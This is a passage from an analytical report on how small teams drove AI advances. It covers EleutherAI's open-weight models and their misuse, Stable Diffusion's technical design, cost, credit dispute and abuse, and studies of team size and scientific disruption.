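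Critics replied that an open release cannot be reversed. A company that runs a model on its own servers can ban a user, add a filter or withdraw the model. The developer of an open-weight model loses those options once others have copied the file, and anyone with a copy can fine-tune it for purposes the developer would not allow. The argument had begun with GPT-2, when The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* disputed the common assumption that wider access to AI is good in itself.

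EleutherAI's history weakens part of its case. Other well-funded organisations did build models like GPT-3, as the group predicted, but "just about anyone" could not. EleutherAI itself had several capable engineers and two corporate sponsors, and it stopped at 20 billion parameters. A spammer or a small extremist group could not have trained GPT-J, but could use it after its release in June 2021.

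### What people did with the models

The promised research appeared. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues used GPT-Neo and GPT-J to measure how much training text language models memorise, and found that larger models memorise more. Kevin Meng and colleagues located where GPT-J stores certain facts and changed them by editing its weights. The first study also needed the Pile. Outsiders could not have done either study with GPT-3 because OpenAI kept its weights and training data private.

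EleutherAI saved copies of GPT-NeoX-20B from different stages of training so that others could study how it learned. This took some effort and involved several crashes, but by early 2023 the group had received no serious requests for the copies. There was much more interest in Pythia, a set of smaller models that the group designed for such studies and released in December 2022. Two papers cited it within a week.

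The best-known misuse of GPT-J came in June 2022. Yannic Kilcher, a machine-learning researcher with a popular YouTube channel, fine-tuned the model on several years of posts from the politics board of 4chan, an anonymous forum notorious for racist abuse. He called the result GPT-4chan, used bots to post thousands of its messages on the board without telling the users, and published the weights. Hundreds of researchers signed a letter condemning his actions. Hugging Face, the website hosting the model, blocked downloads within days, but some copies people had already made remained available elsewhere. In 2023 a seller on a hacking forum advertised WormGPT, a chatbot for writing fraudulent emails, and said it ran on GPT-J.

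The critics were therefore right that a release is permanent and that some people would abuse it, but the known damage was small. GPT-4chan mostly added abuse to an already abusive forum, and nobody has shown that WormGPT made fraud much more common. The value of the research outweighed this harm, so releasing GPT-J looks like a good decision in hindsight. That is largely because the model was weak, and the same reasoning would not justify releasing a model that could help someone make a biological weapon. Black and colleagues similarly wrote that their case depended on the circumstances of that particular release.

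### From volunteers to staff

Biderman spent the summer of 2022 planning to turn EleutherAI into an organisation that could pay people. It became a non-profit research institute in early 2023, funded by donations and grants. More than 20 regular contributors were soon working full-time on research. EleutherAI now lists 15 full- and part-time staff and about a dozen regular volunteers, and says people have downloaded its models more than 100 million times. It still does most of its work on the public Discord server.

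EleutherAI no longer aims to train the largest open model. In 2025 the institute and its partners released the Common Pile, a collection of public-domain and openly licensed text that avoids the Pile's copyright problems. Critics had objected that developers cannot recall weights once they are released, so the institute also took up research on safeguards that survive fine-tuning by a hostile user.

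In August 2025 researchers from EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute reported a test of one such safeguard, the removal of dangerous material before training. They filtered text related to biological weapons out of the training data and trained models slightly larger than GPT-J on the rest. The filtered models knew much less about the subject but did about as well as unfiltered ones on other topics. The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning on up to 300 million tokens of relevant text, and the filtered models resisted this far better than models given safeguards after training. The method has a serious gap, because a filtered model can still use dangerous information from the prompt or a search tool. EleutherAI now runs a programme on safer training of open-weight models with FAR.AI, another research non-profit.

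## Stable Diffusion: a university method trained on a sponsor's machines, 2022

Stable Diffusion generates pictures from written descriptions. Björn Ommer, a professor at LMU Munich, devised the method with four other researchers and tested it on a modest amount of hardware. Stability AI, a London start-up, then paid for a much larger training run, and the model's weights became public on 22 August 2022. Anyone with a good gaming graphics card could run Stable Diffusion at home, whereas its best-known rivals, OpenAI's DALL-E 2 and Midjourney, ran only on their makers' servers.

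### Making pictures out of noise

Jascha Sohl-Dickstein and three colleagues introduced diffusion models in 2015, using ideas from thermodynamics. *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (Ho, Jain and Abbeel, 2020), from the University of California, Berkeley, first showed that the models could make high-quality pictures.

A diffusion model learns by repairing damaged pictures. The training program takes a real picture and mixes in random noise over 1,000 small steps, until almost nothing of the original remains. It can also jump straight to any step, using

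noisy value = √a × original value + √(1 − a) × noise

The number a falls from nearly 1 at the first step to about 0.00004 at the last. At step 500 of the Berkeley team's schedule, the two multipliers are 0.28 and 0.96. If a pixel has a brightness of 0.5, on a scale from −1 to 1, and the program draws a noise value of −1.2, the noisy pixel is 0.28 × 0.5 + 0.96 × (−1.2) ≈ −1.01. The network receives the noisy picture and the step number, and estimates the noise in every pixel. If its estimate for this pixel is −1.0, the squared error is 0.04. Training reduces the average of these squared errors.

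To make a new picture, the program starts with pure noise, removes a small part of the noise that the network detects, and repeats this 1,000 times. Each repetition takes a pass through the network, so the method is slower than a GAN, which needs only one pass per picture. The Berkeley team needed 300 seconds to make 128 pictures of 256 × 256 pixels. But training avoids the instability of GANs.

The 2015 theory weighted the errors at different steps differently. Ho and colleagues got much better pictures by ignoring the weights. On the small colour images of CIFAR-10, this lowered their FID score from 13.5 to 3.2. FID compares the statistics of generated and real pictures, and lower is better. That beat every other model in their comparison that worked without category labels.

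They ran every experiment on a single TPU board, lent by the Google programme that also supplied EleutherAI. Training the CIFAR-10 model took 10.6 hours, or about 5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP at 30% of peak speed, ten times the compute used to train AlexNet. The longest run on larger images took less than two weeks.

### Crowson's notebooks

These diffusion models could now make good pictures, but they did not take written instructions. A popular way of adding them used CLIP, which OpenAI released in January 2021. One of CLIP's two networks turns a picture into a list of numbers, and the other turns a sentence into a list of the same length. OpenAI trained them on captioned pictures so that a picture and its caption get similar lists. CLIP can therefore measure how well a picture matches a description, though it cannot make pictures itself.

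Katherine Crowson, a member of EleutherAI, used CLIP to steer VQGAN, an image generator that Ommer had built in Heidelberg with Patrick Esser and Robin Rombach. As Crowson, Biderman and colleagues (2022) explain in *VQGAN-CLIP*, the program starts with a random picture and uses CLIP to compare it with the user's text. It then runs a backward pass through CLIP and VQGAN to find how to change VQGAN's input so that the picture matches the text more closely. The program repeats this 400 times, each time scoring many randomly cropped and distorted copies of the picture because the signal from a single copy is too erratic.

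This needed no training, since both networks already existed. Crowson published the code in April 2021 as a notebook, a document whose code people can run in a web browser, and it could run on the free chips Google offered. One picture took about 16 minutes on the slowest chip tested and about 4 minutes on a good gaming graphics card. Volunteers rated from 1 to 5 how well pictures matched 12 prompts. Crowson's method averaged 4.6, against 3.3 for the best version of OpenAI's GLIDE that outsiders could test. OpenAI had denied the team access to the full-size models.

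Websites built on the method had produced more than 10 million pictures by early 2022. Ryan Murdock developed a very similar technique at the same time but did not release it, and he declined an invitation to be a co-author. Crowson later became Stability AI's lead developer of generative AI.

### How latent diffusion works

Diffusion models needed a lot of computation because the network processed every pixel at every step. Training the most powerful ones took 150 to 1,000 days of work by an Nvidia V100 GPU, according to Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*. Much of that computation went into details that people can barely see. To reduce it, the team compressed the picture first and ran diffusion on the compressed version, called the latent.

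The compressor is an autoencoder, the same kind of network that the first deepfake software used. A 512 × 512 picture with three colour values per pixel has 786,432 numbers. Stable Diffusion's encoder reduces it to a 64 × 64 grid with four numbers at each position, or 16,384 numbers, 48 times fewer. During the autoencoder's training, a discriminator like the one in a GAN penalises blurry reconstructions.

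The program then adds noise to the latent instead of the pixels, and a second network, a U-Net, learns to estimate that noise as in the Berkeley method. The U-Net shrinks its maps of the picture in stages to capture the overall layout, then enlarges them to restore detail.

The U-Net takes in text through the Transformer's attention formula. The queries come from positions in the picture, and the keys and values come from the words of the description. Where the network is forming a hat, it can therefore give more weight to the words "red hat" than to the rest of the description.

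Attention alone tends to follow the text too loosely, so the program exaggerates its effect. At each step, it estimates the noise once with the description (c) and once without it (u), and then uses

u + s × (c − u)

If the two estimates for one number are 0.3 and 0.2, and s is 7.5, the program uses 0.2 + 7.5 × 0.1 = 0.95. Rombach and colleagues found that even a low s of 1.5 improved their text model's FID from 23.3 to 12.6. After the last step, the decoder turns the latent into a full-size picture in a single pass.

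The team tested how far to compress pictures by comparing grids whose sides were 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 times shorter than the picture's, with the same computing budget for each. Factors of 4 to 16 worked best. Smaller factors made training slow, and a factor of 32 lost too much information.

Arash Vahdat and two colleagues at Nvidia had already combined an autoencoder with diffusion in 2021, but they trained both parts together and so had to balance two competing aims. Ommer's group trained the autoencoder first and then kept it fixed. This was simpler, gave better scores on celebrity faces (5.1 against 7.2, where lower is better), and let the group reuse one autoencoder for many models.

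### What the university trained

The table compares the group's models with the strongest earlier ones for which the paper lists training compute. StyleGAN2 is a GAN from Nvidia, and ADM is a diffusion model from OpenAI that works directly on pixels. ADM's ImageNet version includes a separate network that enlarges small pictures.

| Pictures | Latent diffusion, V100-days | FID | Earlier model | V100-days | FID |
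| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Faces | 26 | 4.98 | StyleGAN2 | 32 | 3.80 |
| Churches | 18 | 4.02 | StyleGAN2 | 64 | 3.86 |
| Bedrooms | 60 | 2.95 | ADM | 232 | 1.90 |
| ImageNet | 271 | 3.60 | ADM | 349 | 3.85 |

Latent diffusion took less compute in every row but gave better pictures only on ImageNet, the most varied collection. These figures exclude the compute used to train the autoencoders. The paper lists two autoencoders, which took 29 and 66 V100-days to train. That would cancel the saving for someone who wanted only one model to generate pictures of churches.

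Rombach and colleagues wrote that they trained nearly all their models on a single A100, which they counted as equal to 2.2 of the older V100 chips. That is plausible for the small models, but the ImageNet model would have taken four months on one chip. The group's text-to-image model, with 1.45 billion parameters, trained on 680 images at a time, which is a lot for one chip. They probably used several chips for these two models. Even so, a well-equipped university laboratory could afford this work. The money came from German public research funds, including funding for a project on safe AI for self-driving cars.

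The text-to-image model nearly matched the best published systems on a standard test, with an FID of 12.6 against 12.2 for OpenAI's GLIDE, which had about four times as many parameters. The group published its code and weights, so the method was free to use before Stability AI trained a model with it.

### The enlarged run

Emad Mostaque, a former hedge-fund manager, had founded Stability AI and was renting a large cluster of GPUs from Amazon. He offered the researchers time on it. CompVis' *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card*, which Rombach and Esser wrote for their research group, lists 256 A100 GPUs and 150,000 GPU-hours. Dividing one by the other gives 586 hours, or about 24 days. An A100 has a peak speed of 3.12 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s at 16 bits, so at 30% of peak the run used

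150,000 × 3,600 × 3.12 × 10¹⁴ × 0.3 ≈ 5 × 10²² FLOP

That is close to the total for GPT-NeoX-20B and about 50 times the group's ImageNet run. The 30% is a guess and probably too high. The training steps that CompVis lists for the final version add up to about 2.4 billion pictures, counting repeats, or four to five per GPU per second. That looks slow for a network of this size, so the true total could be several times lower.

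Mostaque put the market price at $600,000, according to The Decoder's *Training cost for Stable Diffusion was just $600,000*. This works out at $4 per GPU-hour. At the $2 assumed earlier for GPT-NeoX-20B, the total would be $300,000. Neither figure includes salaries, failed runs or data collection.

Mostaque also guessed that DALL-E 2 had taken about a million A100-hours to train, nearly seven times as many as Stable Diffusion. He had no access to his competitor's records, so the comparison is weak evidence that Stable Diffusion was cheaper to train.

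Stable Diffusion's training run used about 6% of the cluster's GPUs. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement* describes the cluster as having 4,000 A100s, and some readers may have concluded that the model needed them all.

### Dividing the credit

| Contribution | Source |
| --- | --- |
| Diffusion models | Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues; Ho, Jain and Abbeel |
| Latent diffusion, and leadership of the large run | Ommer's group at Heidelberg and Munich; Esser at Runway |
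| Text encoder | OpenAI |
| Collection of captioned pictures | LAION |
| GPU time and the public launch | Stability AI |

Esser had moved from Ommer's group to Runway, a New York company that makes AI tools for video. He and Rombach led the work on Stable Diffusion.

The group had trained its own text encoder for the original paper, but for Stable Diffusion it used the text encoder from OpenAI's CLIP and left the weights unchanged. OpenAI had released that encoder for free, and it became an important part of a competitor to OpenAI's own DALL-E 2.

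LAION, a German non-profit group, supplied the data. *LAION-5B* (2022) describes the collection, which has 5.85 billion pairs of pictures and captions from the web, including 2.32 billion in English. Nobody asked the artists and photographers who made the pictures for permission. LAION used CLIP to discard pairs in which the caption did not fit the picture, whereas Fei-Fei Li had paid people to check the pictures for ImageNet. For the later stages of training, another program based on CLIP, trained on ratings by early testers, selected the more attractive pictures.

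Stability AI's role led to a public quarrel. In October 2022 Runway released version 1.5 of the weights itself. Stability AI asked Hugging Face to take them down, then withdrew the request. In June 2023 Forbes reported that Mostaque had exaggerated his company's role and that some of its press releases had not mentioned where the model came from. PetaPixel's *‘So Many Things Don’t Add Up’* (2023) quotes Ommer complaining to Forbes that Stability AI "did not even know about this thing when we created it". Mostaque replied that the company had repeatedly described itself as a collaborator.

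The record partly supports both of them. Ommer was right about latent diffusion, which his group published in December 2021 without the company's help. But the model the public used came from the later training run. In LMU Munich's *Revolutionizing image generation by AI* (2022), Ommer himself said the extra computing power and training examples had turned the group's model into one of the most powerful of its kind. Stability AI named Esser and Rombach as the project's leaders when it announced the model, and Mostaque called his company a "catalyst" in an interview with Weights & Biases, a maker of machine-learning software.

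Five people developed the method, about as many as did the decisive work in the other cases, and two of them led the large training run. The authors paid little or nothing for that run, but the hardware was far beyond a university laboratory's budget. The institution is harder to assess because Ommer's group had public funding and years of experience with image generators, but nothing like the resources that Google gave the Transformer team.

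### A model for home computers

Before the launch, 10,000 testers were making 1.7 million pictures a day. The finished model needed less than 10 gigabytes of graphics memory and took a few seconds to make a picture. Its weights fit in a file of a few gigabytes, which people could download in minutes and keep.

Users no longer depended on a company's permission, price or rules, as Ommer had wanted. In LMU Munich's *We are not taking part in the scaling race with our algorithms* (2023), he explained that an open model needs the expensive training only once, and others can then fine-tune it with their own data and keep that data private. Volunteers soon wrote free programs that made the model easier to use, and thousands of people fine-tuned it to draw particular subjects or styles.

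The open release also made the safeguards easy to bypass. Stability AI's web version, which cost about $12 for 1,000 pictures, rejected requests for sexual or violent images. The downloadable code included a filter that blocked pictures it classified as sexual, but users could delete it. The licence prohibited harmful uses, but nobody could enforce that ban on a private computer. CompVis had warned that the training data contained adult material and that the model was unfit for products without further safeguards.

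In November 2022 Stability AI released version 2, which made sexual images harder to produce because the company had removed such pictures from the training data (Fortune, 2022). Removing them was a much stronger safeguard than a removable filter, but it came too late, because people who disliked the change could keep using version 1, released three months earlier.

### Abuse

Rombach and colleagues had foreseen the main harm, writing that cheaper image generation would make deepfakes easier to create and that deepfakes disproportionately harmed women. People later used Stable Diffusion and models derived from it to make sexual images of real women and girls without their consent. In 2023 the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to remove child sexual abuse material from the internet, reported that offenders were using open image models to produce such material.

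Some of the training data was illegal. In December 2023 researchers at Stanford University reported that LAION-5B contained links to images of child sexual abuse. LAION had assembled the collection cheaply, using automatic filters because it was far too large for people to inspect, and the filters had missed this material. LAION withdrew the collection and published a cleaned version in 2024.

The harm from this release is much clearer than the harm from GPT-J. That harm also did not require a model near the state of the art, since Stable Diffusion was weaker than DALL-E 2. The release benefited artists, researchers and hobbyists, but the developers could have removed sexual images from the training data first and still kept most of those benefits. Determined people could still have fine-tuned the model on such images, but abuse would have been harder for everyone else.

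Lawmakers have since acted against one form of this abuse, the "nudification" app, which turns an ordinary photograph into a fake nude. Such apps existed before Stable Diffusion, but open image models made them easier to build. An EU ban on them began to apply on 2 December 2026 and also covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material. Regulators can use the ban against companies that offer these tools, but it will do less about someone who runs an old copy of the weights at home, because there is no service to shut down.

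### The bills and the departures

Stability AI raised $101 million at a valuation of $1 billion soon after the launch, according to The Decoder. It had trouble making money from a model that anyone could use for free. It projected $11 million in revenue and $153 million in costs for 2023, according to *Instability at Stability AI*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

Computing was Stability AI's largest expense as it continued to train new models. Data Center Dynamics, citing Forbes, reported that the company was on course to spend $99 million on computing in 2023, 165 times the price Mostaque gave for the Stable Diffusion run. By October it was planning not to pay Amazon's $7 million bill for August, and it owed Google $1 million and CoreWeave $600,000. It also told investors that it could bring in $139 million in 2024, about 98% of its projected revenue, by reselling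 computing power.

Fortune (2024) reported that Mostaque resigned in March 2024 after quarrels with investors and the departure of many senior staff. Rombach, Andreas Blattmann and Dominik Lorenz, three of the paper's five authors, had joined Stability AI after publishing it. Sumability's *Stable Diffusion Authors Resign as Stability AI Faces Lawsuits and Financial Struggles* reports that they also resigned and that the company was facing lawsuits over its use of art and photographs. Rombach later co-founded Black Forest Labs, which makes the Flux image models, according to EgoistAI's *Emad Mostaque*. Blattmann and Esser were among the other founders.

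Ommer stayed in Munich. In the 2023 interview, he said his group did not want to join the race to build larger models, but he conceded that even small ones depend on access to a data centre. He wanted Germany to build a central computing facility so that its researchers and companies would not have to rely on foreign businesses.

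## What the five cases share, and whether small teams are special

The table shows how well each of these five advances fits the common description of a few people with modest hardware. GPT-1 and EleutherAI's two largest models have their own rows because different organisations supplied the machines. The fifth column compares each run with others of its time by dividing its training compute by that of the largest run Epoch AI lists for the two years up to its publication.

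| Advance | People who did the decisive work | Hardware | Training compute | Share of largest recent run | Who paid for the hardware | Main inputs from others |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlexNet (2012) | 3 | 2 gaming GPUs | 4.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP | 78% | Geoffrey Hinton | ImageNet's labelled photographs, CUDA, convolutional networks |
| GANs (2014), first test | 1 | Probably 1 GPU | At most about 3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP | 0.1% | Goodfellow or his university | MNIST digits, Theano |
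| Transformer (2017) | 8 | 8 GPUs | 9.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP | 0.15% | Google | Attention |
| GPT-1 (2018) | 4 | 8 GPUs | 8.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP | 1% | OpenAI | The Transformer, pretraining, 7,000 books |
| GPT-J (2021) | 2 | 32 TPU boards | 1.5 × 10²² FLOP | 5% | Google | GPT-3's published design, rotary embeddings |
| GPT-NeoX-20B (2022) | 3 lead authors of 17 | 96 GPUs | 5.7 × 10²² FLOP | 3% | CoreWeave | GPT-3's published design and settings |
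| Stable Diffusion (2022) | 5 for the method, 2 for the large run | 256 GPUs | 5 × 10²² FLOP | 2% | Stability AI | Diffusion models, OpenAI's text encoder, LAION's captioned pictures |

The shares are accurate to an order of magnitude at best. Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-1 is about a fifth of OpenAI's. The estimate for AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program that DeepMind introduced in October 2017, is even less certain. Epoch AI now lists it at 6.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, but *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) cites an analysis that put it at two-thirds of GPT-3's total, or about 2 × 10²³ FLOP. With the higher figure, GPT-1's share would be 0.04%. The GAN row covers only Goodfellow's first evening. Epoch AI puts the GAN in the published paper at 5.2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, which is 20% of the largest recent run.

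### Four kinds of advance

AlexNet was a top result at a time when top results took little compute. The largest run of the previous two years, a Google image network from July 2012, used only about 28% more. Google could easily have used more compute than the Toronto team, since in 2007 it had trained a language model on 1,500 machines with three times AlexNet's compute. The Toronto team's methods were also available to others. Sevilla and colleagues point out that researchers had trained neural networks on GPUs since about 2005, had trained one with 100 million parameters by 2009, and had built networks as deep as AlexNet by 2010. AlexNet was near the top of the compute range only briefly. In January 2013, Google published a language model that had taken 5.5 times as much compute.

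GANs and the Transformer were new ideas that a small experiment could confirm. Goodfellow's test took one evening, and the base Transformer trained in 12 hours. In late 2015, companies had begun to train some models with 10 to 100 times the compute of other notable ones, and by 2017 most researchers were far from being able to match the largest runs. The Transformer team did not need a run of that size to show that the design worked. GPT-1 mostly belongs in this group too. It set its records using eight GPUs, although the abilities that made the approach famous appeared only in its much larger successors.

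EleutherAI replicated a known result on borrowed hardware. Because OpenAI had published its design, the volunteers could skip most of the research, but they still had to do the training. Training GPT-NeoX-20B took only 18% as much compute as training GPT-3, yet it required a company's cluster.

Stable Diffusion was an efficient redesign that was scaled up with a sponsor's support. Ommer's group could afford to develop latent diffusion but not to carry out the final training run, which wasn't small even among image generators. Epoch AI estimates that Imagen, which Google introduced in May 2022, took 1.5 × 10²² FLOP to train, less than a third of Stable Diffusion's total. It estimates that Google's Parti, introduced a month later, took ten times as much as Stable Diffusion.

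"A few people with modest hardware" therefore fairly describes GANs, the Transformer, GPT-1 and the university stage of latent diffusion. AlexNet's hardware was also inexpensive, but its training run was one of the larger ones of its day. The description does not fit GPT-J, GPT-NeoX-20B or the released version of Stable Diffusion.

### What the cases have in common

None of the cases was small in all four senses of the word. All had few people doing the decisive work, which is unsurprising because that was a reason for choosing them. The people involved also paid little or nothing for their hardware. They differed in the other two respects:

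- AlexNet had a large training run for its date and a strong university group.
- GANs, the Transformer and GPT-1 had small training runs and strong institutions.
- EleutherAI had no large institution, but it borrowed a lot of hardware.
- Stable Diffusion had an experienced university group and a lot of borrowed hardware.

Every team had a strong institution behind it, a lot of hardware, or both. Seven models are too few to establish a rule, and Howard and Ruder, whose pretraining method GPT-1 extended, are a near-exception.

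Other groups, such as the Swiss laboratory behind DanNet, were usually close behind or slightly ahead, so it is hard to argue that any one of these teams was indispensable. This does not show that a larger team would have made the advances first.

The five cases are also not fully independent, because a few well-connected people contributed to more than one of them. Ilya Sutskever worked on both AlexNet and GPT-1. Alec Radford worked on GANs and GPT-1 and was the first author of the paper on CLIP, which Stable Diffusion used. Five overlapping cases can't show whether small teams in general are more inventive.

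### The case for small teams

Research on science as a whole seems to offer a better test, because it covers millions of papers, including ones that had little influence. The best-known study appeared in *Nature* in 2019, and *Bigger Is Not Always Better for Team Science* (Williams) reported at the time that small groups tend to beat large collaborations at producing breakthroughs. An earlier version, *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It* (Wu, Wang and Evans, 2017), describes the method and results.

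The study used a measure called the disruption index:

D = (N_F − N_B) / (N_F + N_B + N_R)

For a given paper, N_F is the number of later papers that cite it but none of its references. N_B is the number that cite both the paper and at least one of its references, and N_R is the number that cite at least one of its references but not the paper. The index runs from −1 to 1. A paper gets a high score if later researchers cite it but not its sources, because it has apparently displaced them. If they keep citing the sources too, the paper has developed existing work and gets a low score.

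Suppose a new paper lists one reference, an earlier method. Of 100 later papers that cite either one, 50 cite only the new paper, 20 cite both and 30 cite only the earlier method. Then D = (50 − 20)/100 = 0.30, which is mildly disruptive.

Wu and colleagues calculated the index for journal papers, US patents and software projects. As teams grew from one person to fifty, the disruption percentile fell by 70% for papers, 30% for patents and 50% for software. Solo authors were as likely as five-person teams to write a paper in the top 5% by citations, but 72% more likely to write one in the top 5% by disruption. Small teams also drew on older and less popular work, and other researchers took longer to notice their papers.

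Large teams might work on different subjects, so the researchers also compared papers by the same author in teams of different sizes. About two-thirds of the effect remained. But the effect was small to begin with. Each extra author lowered the index by an average of 0.00027, so ten more would reduce the 0.30 in the example to about 0.297. The effect looks much larger in percentiles because most papers score very close to zero, where a tiny change moves a paper past many others.

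In the same study, Wu and colleagues also found that small teams with grants from major government agencies were no more disruptive than large ones, which suggests that having few authors is not enough on its own. Their result for patents depended on who had chosen the citations. Disruption fell as teams grew with inventors' citations, but rose with patent examiners' citations. Wu and colleagues reasonably used the inventors' citations, because examiners tend to cite competing inventions rather than the ones an inventor built on.

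The result changed again when Alexander Petersen and two colleagues controlled for the number of references and citations and found that larger teams were slightly more disruptive. Lin, Li and Wu (2025), in *Team Size and Its Negative Impact on the Disruption Index*, reproduced that finding and traced it to Petersen's group having counted only citations from the first five years after publication. They applied the same model to 1.9 million papers from six different years, with between 1 and 25 years of citations. The small-team advantage reappeared once papers had about ten years of citations, even with the length of the reference list held constant. Papers from different years could differ in other ways, but Lin and colleagues found the same reversal when they measured a single year's papers over a short and a long period. If this is right, small teams' most disruptive work takes a decade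 or more to show up in the data.

### The case against

Huang and Xie (2026), in *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive*, argue that small teams' advantage on the disruption index comes mostly from how the index treats long reference lists. Across 47 million publications, they found that larger teams cite more references. Each additional reference gives later papers another chance to cite something on the list, which tends to lower the original paper's score whatever it contributed.

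Suppose the invented paper also cites a popular textbook. Ten of the 50 papers that were counted as citing only the invented paper also cite the textbook, so they move from N_F to N_B. Another 300 papers cite the textbook and are unrelated to the invented paper, but they all count towards N_R. The index falls from 0.30 to (40 − 30)/400 = 0.025, though the research is the same.

In the real data, the average disruption index fell steeply as reference lists grew to about 30 entries, then levelled off near zero. To see how much of this decline was mechanical, Huang and Xie shuffled the citations at random, which removed any real information about disruption, and found that about 85% of the decline remained.

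Huang and Xie then deleted references at random from the papers of larger teams until their reference lists were as short as those of solo authors. After this, disruption rose with team size, whether they counted 2 years of citations or 30, which directly challenges the argument about timing. But the correction may go too far, because deleting references raises the index and they deleted them only from papers with two or more authors. If the deletion removes the one earlier paper that everybody cites alongside a new one, the new paper will look disruptive when it isn't. Huang and Xie describe the exercise as a diagnosis of the index, not as proof that larger teams cause more disruption.

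Their main alternative is the one-reference disruption index, or 1D, which applies the original formula to one reference at a time and averages the results. The invented paper scores 0.30 against the earlier method, as before, and (60 − 10)/(60 + 10 + 300) = 0.14 against the textbook. The average is 0.22, so citing the textbook lowers the score much less. On this index, disruption rose from 0.19 for solo authors to 0.25 for teams of ten or more, although the paper's supplement reports a rise of only 0.019.

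To check that 1D measures something real, Huang and Xie tested whether it could pick out papers that experts had honoured. Each score in the table is the probability that a randomly chosen honoured paper ranks above a randomly chosen ordinary one, so 0.50 is no better than chance.

| Honour | Papers tested | Original index | 1D |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nobel Prize | 468 | 0.73 | 0.98 |
| Lasker Awards (medicine) | 99 | 0.60 | 0.98 |
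| *Physical Review* milestones | 270 | 0.40 | 0.98 |
| *Science* breakthroughs of the year | 318 | 0.26 | 0.95 |
| Turing Award (computer science) | 38 | 0.79 | 0.94 |
| Test of Time awards (computer science) | 276 | 0.55 | 0.94 |

The original index does badly here, and on two of the lists it usually ranks the honoured papers below ordinary ones. But experts honour important work, which need not be disruptive. The length of the reference list predicts the honours poorly, so it does not explain 1D's success. Citation counts are a more likely explanation, because a paper with far more citations than most of its references will have a high 1D almost regardless of what it did.

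### The reply

Lingfei Wu, the first author of the original study, and two colleagues made a similar objection the same month in *Large Teams Consistently Develop Science* (Lin, Yang and Wu, 2026). Their example is a 1995 experiment that produced a Bose–Einstein condensate, an unusual state of very cold matter, from sodium atoms. It contributed to a Nobel Prize, but another group had made the first such condensate from rubidium a few months earlier, and later papers usually cite both. The original index gives the sodium paper −0.55, as expected for work that extended a recent discovery, while 1D gives it +0.61.

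The cause is the paper's less famous references. A reference can have a negative score only if more than half of the papers that cite the new work also cite that reference, and an obscure reference has too few citations for that. If the invented paper, which has 70 citations, also listed a source that only two other papers cite, one of them among those 70, that source would score 68/71 = 0.96. The paper's 1D would rise from 0.22 to 0.46, while the original index would barely move. Longer reference lists can therefore distort 1D too, but in the opposite direction.

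Of 511 Nobel-winning papers, 107 count as developing earlier work on the original index, and 106 of those have positive scores on 1D. Lin and colleagues also showed that ignoring the sign of the original index, so that −0.5 counts the same as 0.5, raised its score on the Nobel test from 0.78 to 0.89, compared with 0.97 for 1D on the same papers. Much of 1D's advantage may therefore come from separating major work from minor work, rather than disruption from development.

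Huang and Xie had already defined a version of 1D that gives more weight to frequently cited references, but used the unweighted version for their results. The reply gives scores and rough citation counts for four of the sodium paper's 12 references. Weighting those four by citations gives about −0.34, so the weighted version might remove much of the problem. Repeating the comparison of team sizes with the weighted version would be worthwhile.

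The reply supports only half of the claim that large teams develop existing work and small teams disrupt it. In 9.4 million journal articles, it compares papers with equal numbers of references and finds that papers by larger teams are more likely to fall in the bottom 5% of the original index. This supports the claim about large teams, but it does not show that small teams produce more of the papers at the top. The two sides also disagree on whether the original index is related to the length of the reference list. Lin and colleagues find no consistent relation, while Huang and Xie find a strong one in the same database.

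The general belief that small teams produce more disruptive work is therefore unproven. Any effect of team size on disruption is small on average, and its direction depends on how researchers handle reference lists and how long after publication they count citations.

### Why machine learning is hard to fit in

These studies provide even less evidence about machine learning. Wu and colleagues found their pattern in 90% of disciplines, but computing and engineering were consistent exceptions. Their data covered only journals, but researchers in these fields publish much of their best work at conferences. AlexNet, GANs and the Transformer were all introduced in conference papers. Huang and Xie used a broader database, but their list of Test of Time awards leaves out NeurIPS and ICML, two of the main machine-learning conferences, and only 38 Turing Award papers met their criteria.

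The disruption index might also misjudge the cases in this report. AlexNet was highly disruptive, driving hand-designed methods out of computer vision. But it cites the ImageNet dataset paper, as do many later vision papers, and every paper that cites both lowers AlexNet's disruption score. If small teams' influence takes ten years to appear, it is too early to judge newer work, since even the Transformer paper is only nine years old.

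Another problem is that these studies measure team size by counting authors. The GAN paper has eight, so it would count as the work of a fairly large team, although one person had the idea and built the first version. GPT-NeoX-20B would count as the work of a team of 17.

All five cases succeeded, which is a weakness the studies help to address. Huang and Xie report that 39% of single-author papers in their database had no recorded citations, compared with 14.5% of papers with ten or more authors. Some of the uncited papers are probably editorials and other short pieces, but the gap is large. Huang and Xie left uncited papers out of their main comparisons, as did Wu and colleagues. Even if small teams did produce more disruptive papers among those that were cited, a person working alone would still run a higher risk of being ignored.

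Neither index accounts for hardware or employers, so eight Google researchers with a corporate computer cluster count the same as eight volunteers with a gaming graphics card each.

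## Whether such episodes have become rarer

Small teams can no longer train a leading model from scratch, but they still invent methods that large companies adopt. A university team can reproduce one of a leading model's abilities for a few dollars by starting from weights that a company released for free. In 2026, small groups also began to solve long-standing research problems by paying to use a company's model.

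### Who trains the largest models

Besiroglu and colleagues studied about 650 notable models and counted a model as large if its training compute was in the top quarter for its period. Academic laboratories made about 65% of the large models in the early 2010s and about 10% in the early 2020s. Teams entirely from industry made about 81% of them in 2022. The general growth of compute cannot explain the decline in the academic share, because each model was compared only with others of its period.

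The gap was widest for models that learn from unlabelled data, as GPT-1 did. The largest such model from an academically led team was ProtT5-XXL, a 2020 model of protein sequences. Its developers had access to supercomputers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, but they used less than 1% of the compute that went into industry's largest model.

These figures cover institutions and hardware, so they are weak evidence about team size. For example, the Transformer, made by eight people, and GPT-1, made by four, both count as industry models.

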